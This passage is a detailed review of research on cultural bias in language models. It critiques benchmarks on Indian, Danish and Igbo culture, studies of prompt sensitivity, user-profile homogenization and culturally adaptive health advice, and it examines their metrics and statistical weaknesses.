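In *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?*, Seth, Choudhary and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2023, write 7,200 stories about births, weddings and deaths in four Indian states. They identified the characters' religion or caste and compared each group's share with census figures for the state. Dominant groups made up a far larger share of the characters than of the population. Asking for "another" or "a different" story reduced this bias only sometimes. If 80% of a state's people are Hindu, a model that always writes about the most likely family will describe only Hindu weddings, though one in five should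 be non-Hindu. Seth and colleagues call this pattern "winner-take-all". Scoring each story separately would miss it, since each could accurately describe a Hindu wedding.

### Stories read by people from 71 places

*TALES* (Bhagat, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) recruited more widely than INDICA did, with 108 annotators from 71 cities, towns and villages across India. Six models wrote five stories for each annotator, set in the place they knew best, and the annotator marked anything that misrepresented it. Some stories were in English and others in one of 13 Indian languages.

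The annotators found at least one fault in 88% of the 540 stories, and an average of 5.4 per story. The categories included spelling, grammar and logical errors as well as inaccuracies, clichés and unlikely events, so not all the faults were about culture. Language errors were the main problem outside English. In the languages with the least online text, stories had about four times as many faults as English ones, but only 0.4 cultural inaccuracies each, compared with 0.8 in English. These stories also mentioned fewer culturally specific things, so there was less to get wrong.

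Stories set in places with fewer than 100,000 people had about one more fault than stories set in cities of over a million, and the difference was largest for cultural and factual errors. INDICA can't capture this difference because it groups villages and large cities in the same region.

Bhagat and colleagues turned the annotators' corrections into 1,683 questions, and models answered 77% of the English ones correctly on average. Each model did about as well when tested only on questions based on its own mistakes. A model may therefore answer questions about local customs correctly and still get those customs wrong in a story.

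But *TALES* can't measure disagreement within a place, because only one person read each story. In an earlier stage of the project, a reader from the south objected to a story in which filter coffee was a staple of every South Indian household, since many people there prefer tea. Another said that a wedding ritual in a story was not part of "our culture", which could mean a region, a religion or a caste. Someone else from the same area might have accepted both details. Such disagreement may be common, since two people who reviewed the same quiz question agreed on whether it had a single clear answer only 68.5% of the time.

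### Region, age and gender in Denmark

*INDICA* and *TALES* cover a country of 1.4 billion people, where large regional differences are expected. *DAKULTUR* (Müller-Eberstein, Zhang and van der Goot, 2025) covers a much smaller one, Denmark. In the study, 63 Danes asked three models questions that required knowledge of Danish culture and accepted or rejected the replies, 1,038 in total. Most participants also gave their age, gender and the region where they grew up.

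People under 30 and people from the capital region accepted slightly more replies than others did. To have enough data for each comparison, the researchers had to merge the regions into "capital" and "other", and the ages into under 30 and 30 or over. Each comparison still includes only about 60 people, most of whom probably heard about the study through a university.

The design also makes these differences hard to interpret, because participants rated replies to their own questions. Women asked more about food, everyday life and norms, and men asked more about politics, geography and trivia. If one group accepts more replies, its members may be easier to please, or they may have asked easier questions. To tell these explanations apart, the researchers would have needed both groups to rate the same replies.

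Most of the questions tested knowledge, such as what a hot-dog stand looks like, and few were about norms on which Danes might disagree. Participants avoided political and moral controversies. The study's main result was that the model trained on a large amount of original Danish text had 42% of its replies accepted, compared with 14% and 15% for the two trained only on translated instructions. All three models were versions of Llama-2-7B.

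### One people, two states

Studying a single ethnic group also avoids treating a country as one culture. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026) introduces CAB-Igbo, a benchmark about the Igbo, a people of southern Nigeria whose language has roughly 30 million speakers. Its 296 questions cover family, festivals, food, funerals, proverbs and etiquette. One question is what it means when a kola nut, which hosts offer to guests, breaks into five pieces.

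Uzor and colleagues tested whether models could tell Igbo communities apart. They had models answer as people from Imo, a state whose dialect is close to standard Igbo, or from Ebonyi, whose dialect is less common online. Accuracy differed by 0.1 to 0.6 percentage points between the two.

Every question has the same correct answer for Imo and Ebonyi, so a model with perfect knowledge of both states would also have scored the same on both. The result therefore doesn't show that the models knew nothing about regional differences. Uzor and colleagues acknowledge that the multiple-choice questions may be the wrong tool for detecting such knowledge. They also changed or removed any question that the native speakers checking it couldn't agree on, and Igbo communities may differ on some of those questions.

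The study shows that scores depend heavily on the question format. On 59 of the questions, Gemini 2.0 Flash chose the correct option 97% of the time, but when it had to explain the answer in its own words, only 26% of its explanations were fully correct. GPT-4o mini fell from 87% to 2%. A single Igbo linguist graded the explanations. Another grader might have been more lenient, but probably not enough to close such large gaps.

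### Divisions that nobody has measured

None of these four studies compares people by religion, caste or class. A survey of India suggests that religion, at least, would have been worth including. Pew Research Center (2021) interviewed 29,999 adults face to face in 17 languages. According to The Quint, 80% of Muslims, 67% of Hindus, 66% of Jains and 59% of Sikhs said it was very important to stop women in their community from marrying outside it. Pew also found that southerners objected less to interreligious marriage than people elsewhere, and that graduates objected less than people without degrees.

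Each of these groups includes a large minority who don't share the majority's view. A random panel of five Hindus would reach a four-of-five consensus on this question only about half the time. Otherwise, INDICA's method would leave the answer blank.

Differences that a study doesn't measure can also look like regional ones. If INDICA's southern panel included two Christians and its northern panel none, a religious difference in wedding clothes could appear as a difference between South and North. To separate the two, a study would need to recruit people of several religions in each region. *BanglaSocialBench* (2026), a test of everyday manners in Bangladesh, recruited four Muslims and two Hindus because the two groups use different words for relatives. Two Hindus can point out a term that the others would have missed, but they are too few to show how many Hindus use it. *CultureConverse*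 (2026) combines ethnicity, religion, language and region, but in simulated users rather than real people.

Class and rural life are harder to study because of how researchers recruit participants. Bhagat and colleagues note that over 60% of Indians live in rural areas, yet *INDICA* recruited through a website that probably attracts English speakers with good internet access. *TALES* included small towns and villages, but it compared the quality of stories about them, not their residents' norms. Of the four studies, only *DAKULTUR* reports results by age, and it has just two age groups.

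Researchers who study caste must also decide which groups to compare. India has more than 3,000 castes and subcastes, too many to sample separately. Seth and colleagues used the four broad categories in Indian law, which exist mainly for affirmative action. These categories are useful for checking whether a model leaves out disadvantaged groups, but a category that combines hundreds of castes may contain as many different wedding customs as a region does.

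## Experiments that change the prompt or describe the user

Benchmarks usually present each question in only one way. Some researchers keep the question fixed and change something around it, such as the order of the options or what the prompt reveals about the user. If a model's answers change with the layout of the prompt, its score partly reflects that layout. Most of these experiments use questions about values, because large surveys provide human answers to them, so the results apply to norms only by analogy.

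### Reordering the options

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested three assumptions that researchers make when they use surveys to find out which culture a model resembles:

- stability: the model gives the same answers if the format changes but the meaning doesn't
- extrapolability: a model that resembles a culture on a few issues also resembles it on others
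- steerability: a prompt can make the model answer as people in a given country do

They used five models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large.

To test stability, the researchers took 180 questions that people in 15 countries had answered on four-point scales. With answers converted to a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation between countries was 0.114. The researchers then reversed the order of the options, or had the models reply with an option's text instead of its number. These changes often moved a model's average answer by more than 0.114, so listing "very important" last instead of first could shift the average by more than countries typically differ.

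They also looked for the models' values in their decisions. GPT-4o rewrote job applicants' cover letters in contrasting tones, such as individualist and collectivist, and the five models rated which version they preferred, with ratings converted to a scale from −1 to 1. Asking for reasons before the rating shifted the average preference between letters with a long-term and a short-term outlook by 0.77, but it shifted the preference between letters that differed in their attitude to unequal power by only 0.015. Switching between four-, five- and six-point scales never made a difference of more than 0.09.

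Telling the model that it was a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach shifted preferences by up to 0.37. Khan and colleagues call this a trivial change, but the hiring manager worked for an organization "focused on improvement and progress". That description could reasonably lead the model to prefer a forward-looking letter, and the role had its largest effect on long-term orientation.

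To test extrapolability, meaning whether results on a few cultural dimensions predict results on all of them, the models answered Hofstede's survey as people from 65 countries, and a program grouped the countries by their scores. Groupings based on one or two of the six dimensions matched the grouping based on all six little better than chance. Real survey data gave the same result, so this is a reason not to judge any culture on one or two dimensions, rather than a fault of the models.

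The steerability test prompted models to answer as a typical person from a named country. The distance between the models' answers and people's answers was 6.14 times the distance between people's answers in different countries. Prompts tuned by a program on half the questions reduced the ratio to 1.94. Some of the gap is unavoidable if the national figures are averages, because a model has to pick one of four options and an average can fall between them.

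The ratio of 6.14 is suspiciously large. If two countries typically differ by about 0.11 on a question, it means that the models missed by about 0.7, while picking options at random would miss by about 0.4. There may have been another problem with the first prompt or with how the team coded the replies. The ratio of 1.94 is more believable, and it still means that another country's answers are usually a better guide than the model's imitation.

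### What unstable answers do to country rankings

Suppose the average answer is 0.48 in one country and 0.60 in another, while a model averages 0.50 with the options in one order and 0.62 in the other. Changing the order then changes which country is closer to the model. A ranking of countries by their similarity to the model can therefore separate countries that are far apart on the list, but not neighbours.

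The problem is smaller when researchers compare a model's estimates of different countries' norms, because a shift that affects every country equally leaves their order unchanged. In the everyday norms study, for example, changing the wording and the scale barely altered how much models compressed the differences between societies.

The answer format alone can also produce a ranking. Mazeika and colleagues used forced-choice questions and reported in 2025 that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries above lives in others. Khan and colleagues compared 11 countries in pairs on a four-point scale with no neutral option and also found unequal values. When they added "no preference" as a fifth option, GPT-4o chose it every time. This undermines the claim that the model strongly prefers some nationalities to others, but it doesn't prove that the model has no bias, because "no preference" could be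 a stock reply it learned in training.

### Repeating the tests on newer models

In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) asked 12 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, the ten questions behind the World Values Survey's cultural map. They used 30 versions of the prompt, in neutral, friendly and combative tones. For each model and question, they added the variation between repeated runs to the variation between prompts. This total was larger than the variation between the 12 models in 49 of 117 cases. Changing the tone alone moved one model by 2.4 units on the map, comparable to the distance between some countries.

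Noise was larger than the differences between models on six of the ten questions for GPT-4o but on only one for Claude Sonnet 4.6, although the Claude figure leaves out random variation between runs. Claude still changed its answer about whether homosexuality is justifiable under 25 of 29 alternative prompts. Most of these changes were small, with a standard deviation of 1.23 on a ten-point scale.

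One drawback of the measure is that models that agreed closely with each other would look noisy however steady each one was. The broad result from earlier studies held through all the rewording. Two of the 12 models refused too many questions to be placed on the map. The other ten, including four Chinese models, all fell in the half that emphasises self-expression, where Western countries tend to be. So it is fairly safe to conclude that models lean Western, but not that a particular model is closest to Sweden.

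Two other studies found more encouraging results for prompts. *Carefully Considering Culture* (2026) compared six prompt templates and found that wording had a measurable effect, but a small one compared with the difference between simulating single-culture and multi-culture populations. In *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025), naming a country in the prompt reduced the total distance from six countries' survey answers for seven of eight models. But the improvement was often slight, and not always specific to the country named. Prompting models to answer as French people brought their answers closer to US survey answers by almost as much as prompting them to answer as Americans did.

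### Adding a profile of the user

A chatbot with a memory may know a user's age, job and education. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment by Stereotyping*, tested whether such details help models predict that person's values. They took 1,000 World Values Survey respondents and 55 questions, five from each of 11 topics, and had seven models answer under three conditions:

- no information about the respondent
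- a profile giving age, education, occupation, continent, social class and immigration status
- a conversation between a chatbot and a simulated user with that profile

The accuracy score is the correlation between the model's 55 answers and a respondent's own, averaged over the 1,000 respondents. It is high if the model gives high and low answers to the same questions as the respondent does.

The homogenization rate is the share of people whose own answers are further from their group's centre than the model's answers for them are. Zhong and colleagues grouped people by one attribute at a time, such as age, took each group's median answer to each question as its centre, and averaged the rate over the six attributes.

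Suppose a group answers two questions on ten-point scales. If the group's centre is (4, 7) and one member answers (2, 9), her distance from the centre is √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8.

| Model's answers for her | Distance from the centre | Homogenized? | Accuracy | Distance from her own answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 6) | 1.0 | yes | 1 | 3.6 |
| (1, 10) | 4.2 | no | 1 | 1.4 |
| (9, 10) | 5.8 | no | 1 | 7.1 |

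With only two questions, the correlation is 1 whenever the model and the person both give the second question the higher answer. With 55 questions, it can take values between -1 and 1, but it doesn't measure whether the model's answers are too high or too low overall. The last row shows that a model can also avoid homogenizing a person by getting her answers badly wrong.

These are the results, with the two topics of conversation averaged:

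| Model | Accuracy, no information | Accuracy, profile | Accuracy, conversation | Homogenization, profile | Homogenization, conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 28.0% | 19.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 55.3% | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 69.4% | 46.7% |
| QwQ-32B | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 66.9% | 52.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 79.8% | 40.0% |
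| GPT-5.1 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 80.8% | 32.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 83.2% | 71.7% |

Profiles raised accuracy for five of the seven models. With profiles, homogenization reached 83.2%, compared with a human baseline of about 50%. Zhong and colleagues conclude that profiles improve accuracy by replacing individuals with stereotypes of their groups.

The accuracy gains are smaller than they look. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, note that a correlation across questions can be high even when a predictor gives everyone the same answers, as with world averages in the everyday norms study. With no information about the people, Qwen2.5-7B gave one set of answers for all 1,000 of them and scored 0.60, while the best score with a profile was 0.62. The two models that gained most from profiles, Llama-3.1-70B and QwQ-32B, started with unusually poor default answers.

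### What shuffling the groups can show

Models might give answers near the group's centre for reasons unrelated to the group, such as a tendency to choose middling options. Zhong and colleagues checked for this with a permutation test. They shuffled the group labels at random 10,000 times, so that a 25-year-old might be labelled a pensioner, and recalculated the homogenization rate each time. They counted the real rate as significant if it was higher than 95% of the rates from shuffled labels.

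Five models passed the test for all six attributes, Qwen2.5-7B for three and Llama-3.1-8B for one. So for those five, the profile moved answers towards the person's real group. But the test can't show that this movement accounts for the whole gap between 50% and 83%. Qwen2.5-7B scored 69.4% even though it failed the test for half the attributes, so a model can score far above 50% without relying much on the groups.

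The groups are also very broad. An age group includes people from all over the world. Country is not one of the six attributes, although people's answers in this survey differ more by country than by age, education or income.

### How much homogenization a good predictor would show

Someone who knows only a person's group can minimize their average error by guessing near the group's centre. The mean gives the smallest average squared error, and the median gives the smallest average absolute error. A predictor that guesses this way homogenizes everyone who isn't already at the centre, so its homogenization rate is close to 100%.

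Zhong and colleagues got the 50% baseline from a different comparison, checking whether a random member of the same group gave answers closer to the centre than the respondent's. Both people come from the same group, so each is equally likely to be closer, and the result must be about 50% for any group. A model could match this baseline by guessing the answers of a random member. But if answers in the group have variance σ², guessing a random member's answer gives an average squared error of 2σ², because both people's answers vary, while guessing the mean gives only σ². A model that knows only the group and guesses its mean would therefore have to double its squared error to match the human baseline.

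Better information hardly lowers the rate. The best predictor still hedges towards the centre, because it allows for whatever it doesn't know. The table shows what would happen if the 55 answers varied independently around the group's mean and followed a normal distribution:

| Prediction | Average squared error | Homogenization rate |
|---|---|---|
| A random member's answers | 2σ² | 50% |
| The group's mean | σ² | 100% |
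| Best guess from information that explains 20% of the variation in the group | 0.8σ² | nearly 100% |
| Best guess from information that explains 90% of it | 0.1σ² | about 89% |
| The person's exact answers | 0 | 0% |

Real answers are correlated, which would lower the fourth figure somewhat, but a very good predictor would still be well above 50%. The rate drops to zero only for a perfect copy, because a copy is exactly as far from the centre as the person is. So a rate of 83.2% is not evidence that a model ignores information about individuals. All seven models are below the rate that a good predictor with the same profiles would show, and Llama-3.1-8B's rate of 28.0% probably reflects large errors rather than success at preserving differences between individuals. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) found a similar pattern in an American political survey, where the small Llama model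 was often less accurate than larger ones and also less homogenized.

The 50% baseline does suit one purpose, simulating a population. A researcher who wants 1,000 artificial respondents needs them to disagree as much as real people do, because copies of the average person would misrepresent the distribution of responses. A chatbot advising one user can sensibly guess near the centre, but that guess will be wrong for users with unusual views, so asking may work better.

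### Whether models exaggerate what a group predicts

Stereotyping usually means exaggerating the differences between groups as well as guessing each group's average. Given only a profile, a good predictor would make guesses that differ between profiles about as much as the true averages do. Researchers can check whether models do this by comparing the differences between their guesses with the differences between the true averages.

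In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) described 14,000 European Social Survey respondents to models, 500 from each of 28 countries. Each description used 31 attributes, including country, education and personal values, and the models' answers to 15 questions were compared with the person's own. The attributes explained 19% of the variation in people's answers, so an ideal predictor's guesses would have 0.19 times the variance of the real answers. The variance that the attributes explained in the models' answers was much larger, at 0.62 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.47 for GPT-5-mini. The models' answers therefore varied with the descriptions two to three times as much as the descriptions justified.

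The models also used the information poorly. An ideal predictor's guesses would correlate with individuals' answers at about 0.44 (the square root of 0.19), but the models' guesses correlated at only 0.28 and 0.26. One reason is that they relied too heavily on attributes that sound related to the question, such as caring for nature when the question was about climate change. However, the models did not exaggerate every difference. GPT-5-mini, for example, answered "quite interested" in politics for 89% of the respondents.

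*When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) compared four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a simple lookup table that gives the most common answer among real people with the same demographics. On World Values Survey questions, the models were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than their non-AI baseline. On American social attitudes, they at best tied with the lookup table. The larger models exaggerated the role of demographics at least as much as the smallest did. People's politics explained about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in a model's answers.

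Zhong and colleagues also measured whether models exaggerate the distances between groups, and these results support the charge of stereotyping better than the homogenization rate does. Five of the seven models exaggerated the distances when given a profile, and QwQ-32B made them 1.77 times their real size. GPT-5.1 homogenized 80.8% of people but slightly understated the distances, at 0.95 times their real size, so the two measures can give opposite impressions of the same model.

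The finding that models exaggerate some groups seems to conflict with the everyday norms study, in which they compressed differences between societies. The attributes models rely on may partly explain this. In the European data, Suchecki and Florès found that personal values accounted for 37% of what the description explained in people's answers, but 53% in Gemini's and 70% in GPT-5-mini's, while country accounted for less in the models' answers than in people's. A model can therefore overstate how much a person's values predict their answers and understate how much their country does. The studies also differ in whether the model estimates a society's average or answers for one person.

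### Replacing the profile with a conversation

In the third condition, Zhong and colleagues replaced the profile with a conversation about careers or investments, with GPT-5 playing the user. In one example, a 57-year-old Serbian clerk asks which short course would raise his pay fastest. After up to five exchanges, the tested model answered the 55 survey questions from the user's point of view.

Homogenization fell for all seven models, to below 50% for five of them. Zhong and colleagues suggest that a model relies on a stereotype when given a compact profile, whereas a conversation gives it evidence about the individual. But GPT-5 invented the user's side of the conversation from the profile alone, so any further hints about the clerk's outlook were made up. Following them would move the answers away from the group's centre without moving them closer to the real clerk's views.

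The accuracy scores fit this explanation. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3 had the largest drops in homogenization, and both became less accurate than with no information. Llama-3.1-70B, QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-72B were still more accurate than with no information, but less accurate than with a profile.

The effect also depended on conversation length. In a test with 200 users, GPT-5.1 homogenized 85% of them after one exchange, 81% after three and 24% after five. DeepSeek-V3's rate fell more gradually, from 62% to 37%, while Qwen2.5-72B's stayed above 70% throughout.

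Real conversations would be better evidence than profiles. Zhong and colleagues used 80 from PRISM, a collection of people's chats with chatbots. With these, the answers of three out of four models moved significantly further from the group centres than with profiles. However, the researchers measured only the distance from the centres, not whether the answers came closer to the users' own values.

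The instructions also differed. The prompt with a profile told the model to act as a chatbot that tailors its answers to the user, while the prompt with a conversation told it to adopt the user's perspective. This difference may explain some of the change. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) shows how much the form of a cue can matter. Models' responses to Black and white users correlated at about 0.98 when the prompt signalled race in the same way, but responses to the same group correlated at only about 0.66 when it signalled race in different ways.

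Zhong and colleagues also gave GPT-5.1 the profile and statements drawn from the respondent's survey answers, such as that the user strongly values family. Homogenization rose from 81.4% to 93.3%. They take this as a warning that an assistant's memory could strengthen stereotypes. The rise could equally reflect better predictions, since a model that makes fewer large errors gives answers far from the centre less often. They don't report accuracy for this condition, which could help decide between the two explanations.

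A model's answers can become more varied without matching individual people any better. Ahn and colleagues examined a version of GPT-4.1 that other researchers had trained further on people's survey answers. The spread of its answers rose from 63% to 93% of the human spread, but the model became worse at predicting how particular people differed from the average.

Those differences are partly predictable. In another of Ahn and colleagues' datasets, the same people answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart. The researchers isolated the lasting part of how a person differs from others on a specific question, excluding any general tendency to give high or low answers. People's earlier answers recovered 58% of this lasting difference, and a model given a detailed description of the person recovered about 10%. The description left out the earlier answers to those questions, so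 it could help the model only where something else the person had said was relevant.

The content of a description may matter more than its length. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026) found that adding more demographic attributes to a prompt can reduce a model's agreement with human annotators. In *ExpertIVS* (2026), demographics added little once the prompt included a written account of a person's values, and helped mainly on questions the account didn't cover.

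## Tests set in conversations and simulated situations

A chatbot may be able to state that many Afghans fast during Ramadan and still tell an Afghan patient who is fasting to take a tablet at noon. To avoid this mistake, it has to recognize that fasting is relevant to a question about tablets, infer from what the patient has said whether they are fasting, and change the timing. A benchmark item that names both the country and the custom doesn't test any of these steps.

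The relationship between two people can also change which norm applies. In *Culturally-Aware Conversations*, Havaldar, Rai and colleagues (2025) found that their Indian annotators favoured showing gratitude more at work than in the family, where people tend to see help as a duty. A model that has learned only that Indians thank people warmly could make a son sound distant when he thanks his mother.

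A norm's relevance also depends on the purpose of the question. According to one Australian health guide, Chinese patients may stop taking a prescribed medicine once their symptoms subside. This is useful to a nurse who is about to work with Chinese patients. But a patient who asks about antibiotics needs to know whether stopping early is safe, and a reply that simply went along with the custom could harm them.

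Models often fail to find out which norms apply. In *NormGym* (2026), a test of AI agents in simulated social settings, Claude Opus 5 completed about 96% of its tasks, but it both completed the task and followed the norms only 55% of the time. A model given the norms in its instructions did both 91% of the time.

### Several acceptable replies

Havaldar and colleagues consulted four professors and chose six situations in which cultures differ, such as offering food or talking about one's achievements. They combined these with eight relationships, such as husband and wife or boss and employee. They used OpenAI's o3 to write one conversation for each of the 48 combinations, with five possible replies that make the same point in different styles. In one conversation, a friend asks what changed after a failed exam. In the proud reply, the speaker boasts of a superior study routine, while in the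 humble one, the speaker calls the exam a reminder to work harder.

Three annotators from each of eight countries picked the reply that best fitted their own norms. Havaldar and colleagues accept a range of replies for each country rather than a single reference answer. They number the replies from 1 to 5, take the mean of the three choices, extend the range 0.674 standard deviations to either side, and round both ends to whole numbers. If choices were normally distributed, this range would cover the middle half of the population. The table shows how the rule treats some invented sets of choices.

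| Annotators' choices | Accepted replies | Average score from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 20% |
| 1, 1, 3 | 1 and 2 | 40% |
| 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2 and 3 | 60% |

When the choices are 1, 1 and 3, the rule accepts reply 2, which nobody chose, and rejects reply 3, which one of the three annotators preferred. Although a range around the mean suits a group whose preferences cluster around one style, it doesn't suit a group split between two.

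Havaldar and colleagues tested five models, whose average scores ranged from 49% for India to 64% for America and the Netherlands. They conclude that models adapt best to Western styles, but they do not report what score guessing would get. Guessing would score higher for countries whose annotators disagreed more, because the range of accepted answers would be wider. Some of the gap between India and America could therefore come from greater disagreement among the annotators for America. With 48 conversations, each model's score for a country also has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

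### Patients who follow some norms and avoid others

Havaldar and colleagues told the model which culture to adapt to, whereas *CCBench* (Varadarajan, Yerukola and colleagues, 2026) leaves the culture unstated and tests whether models can infer which norms a particular user follows. It uses 60 personas, ten each for Afghan, Burmese, Chinese, Māori, Nepali and Vietnamese culture. A language model extracted 13 to 20 norms for each culture, along with the values behind them, from health profiles by Mosaica, the publisher of the Cultural Atlas.

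For each value, a random draw decides whether a persona holds it (+1) or doesn't (−1). The persona's position on a norm depends on the average of its stances on the values linked to that norm:

average stance = sum of the persona's stances on the linked values ÷ number of linked values

If the average is above zero, the persona follows the norm. If it is below zero, the persona avoids the norm, and if it is exactly zero, the persona is neutral. Take an invented Afghan persona who holds respect for authority, family duty and religious adherence, but rejects politeness, modesty and privacy:

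| Norm | Linked values and stances | Average | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| May hesitate to ask questions | respect for authority (+1), politeness (−1) | 0 | neutral |
| May leave decisions to a male relative | family duty (+1), religious adherence (+1) | +1 | follow |
| May speak indirectly about sexual health | modesty (−1), privacy (−1) | −1 | avoid |
| Eats only halal food | religious adherence (+1) | +1 | follow |

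OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then wrote, for each persona, 18 dialogues with a chatbot. Three begin with a health or lifestyle question, and 15 begin with messages that real people had sent to chatbots, often about unrelated matters such as homework. Some norms come up directly, as when a persona mentions eating halal food. Others appear only in how the persona talks, such as saying "yes" to mean "I'm listening". Varadarajan and colleagues removed any statement of where a persona was from.

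The tested model reads these dialogues and answers 52 questions from online health forums, which makes 3,120 combinations of persona and question. For each norm that a persona follows or avoids, GPT-5.2 writes a recommendation for how the answer should allow for it, then checks whether the answer does. The follow rate is the share of recommendations that the answers meet for norms the personas follow, and the avoid rate is the share they meet for norms the personas avoid.

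### How the score combines the two rates

The headline score is the harmonic mean of the two rates:

competence score = 2 × follow rate × avoid rate ÷ (follow rate + avoid rate)

After reading the dialogues, GPT-5.2 had a follow rate of 6.5% and an avoid rate of 51.7%. Its score is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.065 × 0.517 ÷ 0.582, or about 0.115. An ordinary average would be 0.291. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower number, so a model can't make up for ignoring the norms people follow by doing well on those they avoid.

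Varadarajan and colleagues also tested the models without the dialogues, with an instruction to look for cultural cues in them, and with a list of the persona's norms. These are the results for GPT-5.2:

| What the model had besides the question | Follow rate | Avoid rate | Published score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.5% | 47.3% | 0.036 |
| The dialogues | 6.5% | 51.7% | 0.115 |
| The dialogues and an instruction to look for cues | 10.3% | 52.5% | 0.172 |
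| A list of the persona's norms | 22.2% | 50.9% | 0.309 |

GPT-5.2's no-context score of 0.036 doesn't match the rates beside it, which give 0.065 when put into the formula. The no-context scores of the other four models are also lower than their rates imply. If 0.065 is right, the dialogues less than doubled GPT-5.2's score, rather than tripling it as the published figures suggest.

### Whether the gap comes from a Western default

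All five models had much higher avoid rates than follow rates when given the dialogues. Varadarajan and colleagues attribute this to a "Western default", in which models do not readily adopt non-Western norms and so appear competent when a persona rejects those norms.

The test without dialogues suggests that much of the gap comes simply from the model's default answers. GPT-5.2 had no information about the personas in that test, yet its avoid rate of 47.3% was more than nine tenths of its rate with the dialogues. A default answer about treatment addresses only the patient and doesn't mention relatives, so it suits a persona who rejects family decision-making even when the model has inferred nothing about them. Varadarajan and colleagues acknowledge that models' default answers lack cultural markers, but they still label the avoid rate "stereotype resistance", which is inaccurate when the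 model has no information about the persona's culture.

It is fairer to compare only what the dialogues added. They raised GPT-5.2's avoid rate by 4.4 percentage points out of a possible 52.7, or 8%, and its follow rate by 3.0 points out of a possible 96.5, or 3%. The model therefore used the dialogues slightly better for norms that personas avoid, but this difference is far smaller than the one between the overall rates of 51.7% and 6.5%.

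Leaving culture out of an answer isn't necessarily Western, either. To test for a Western default, researchers could add personas who follow or avoid norms from, say, Germany and the United States. If models accommodated German norms without prompting, that would support a Western default. If they ignored German norms as often as Nepali ones, the cause would be a general tendency to give short, impersonal advice. *CCBench* can't distinguish these possibilities because none of its six cultures is Western.

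Varadarajan and colleagues also report that models adapt less to personas who follow more of their culture's norms, and suggest that models treat such people as outliers. The gap between the two rates would produce this pattern even if models treated all personas the same way. At its two rates, GPT-5.2 would meet 43% of the recommendations for a persona who follows two norms and avoids eight, and 16% for one who follows eight and avoids two.

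### Why the follow rates are so low

Even with a list of the persona's norms, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a follow rate of only 26.7%. In *NormGym*, by contrast, having the norms solved most of the problem.

One reason may be that an answer gets full marks only if it accommodates every norm the persona follows, and the average Chinese persona follows 7.8. The Chinese norms include reluctance to donate organs and a preference for avoiding appointments on dates containing the number 4. Varadarajan and colleagues kept only questions that GPT-5.2 rated as relevant to over 90% of the norms, but a sensible doctor who was asked about a rash would probably still not mention organ donation or appointment dates. There are no scores for human doctors, so it is unclear how much of the shortfall is due to weaknesses in the models.

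The comparison between models also has problems. The paper's text lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet among the five models, but its tables list DeepSeek-R1 instead, so the results under that name could belong to either model. Qwen-3.5-397B gave no final answer in half the cases with extra context, which explains why it scored only 0.009 when given the list of norms.

### What random values do to the personas

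The benchmark draws personas' values at random, so it doesn't treat every Afghan as equally traditional. This is an improvement on storing one answer per culture. But about half the personas will reject any given value, regardless of how many real Afghans reject it, so the mix of personas is not evidence of variation among real Afghans.

The draws also rule out some common combinations, such as an Afghan patient who eats halal food but doesn't fast in Ramadan. Both norms depend only on religious adherence, so every Afghan persona follows both or neither.

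"Avoid" is also a strong word for some of these positions. A persona gets −1 for not holding a value, which the formula counts as a wish to avoid the related norms. Someone who isn't religious may have no objection to halal meat, and if they don't care either way, it would be fine for an answer to mention it or leave it out.

The neutral position might cover such people, but whether a persona is neutral on a norm depends on how many values the norm is linked to. A norm linked to two values comes out neutral half the time, because the two draws cancel out, while a norm linked to one value never does. All 19 Māori norms are linked to two values, and the average Māori persona is neutral on 10 of them. The scoring leaves out neutral norms, which make up nearly two fifths of the total across the six cultures. *CCBench* therefore doesn't test whether a model can recognise that a user has mixed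 feelings about a custom.

### How far to trust the automatic grader

To check GPT-5.2's grading, two annotators judged 50 responses. They agreed with each other 74% of the time, while GPT-5.2 agreed with one of them 64% of the time and the other 62%. Varadarajan and colleagues' description of the automatic scoring as a "robust proxy" for human judgement is stronger than these figures support. With 50 responses, the true rate behind the 64% figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 76%.

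Some agreement would also occur by chance. GPT-5.2's answers met about 29% of the recommendations when it had the dialogues. If two graders each ticked 29% of items at random, they would agree on about 59%, mostly items both left unticked. The share met may have been different in the 50 responses, but the grader's advantage over chance could be small.

GPT-5.2 also wrote the dialogues and recommendations, helped select the questions, and took the test. It scored highest of the five models that read the dialogues. It may be better at noticing cultural cues, or it may notice cues more easily when it wrote them and, when grading, prefer answers that resemble its own. Having another model and human judges grade the same answers would help distinguish between these explanations.

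### Users who reveal their needs gradually

In *CCBench*, the dialogues are finished before the test begins. *CultureConverse* has the tested model take part in the conversation, so it can ask questions and the user can respond to its advice. The benchmark covers ten regions of East and Southeast Asia and 58 subgroup identities, such as Javanese Muslims and Korean Catholics. Combining the identities with three age groups and two genders makes 348 personas.

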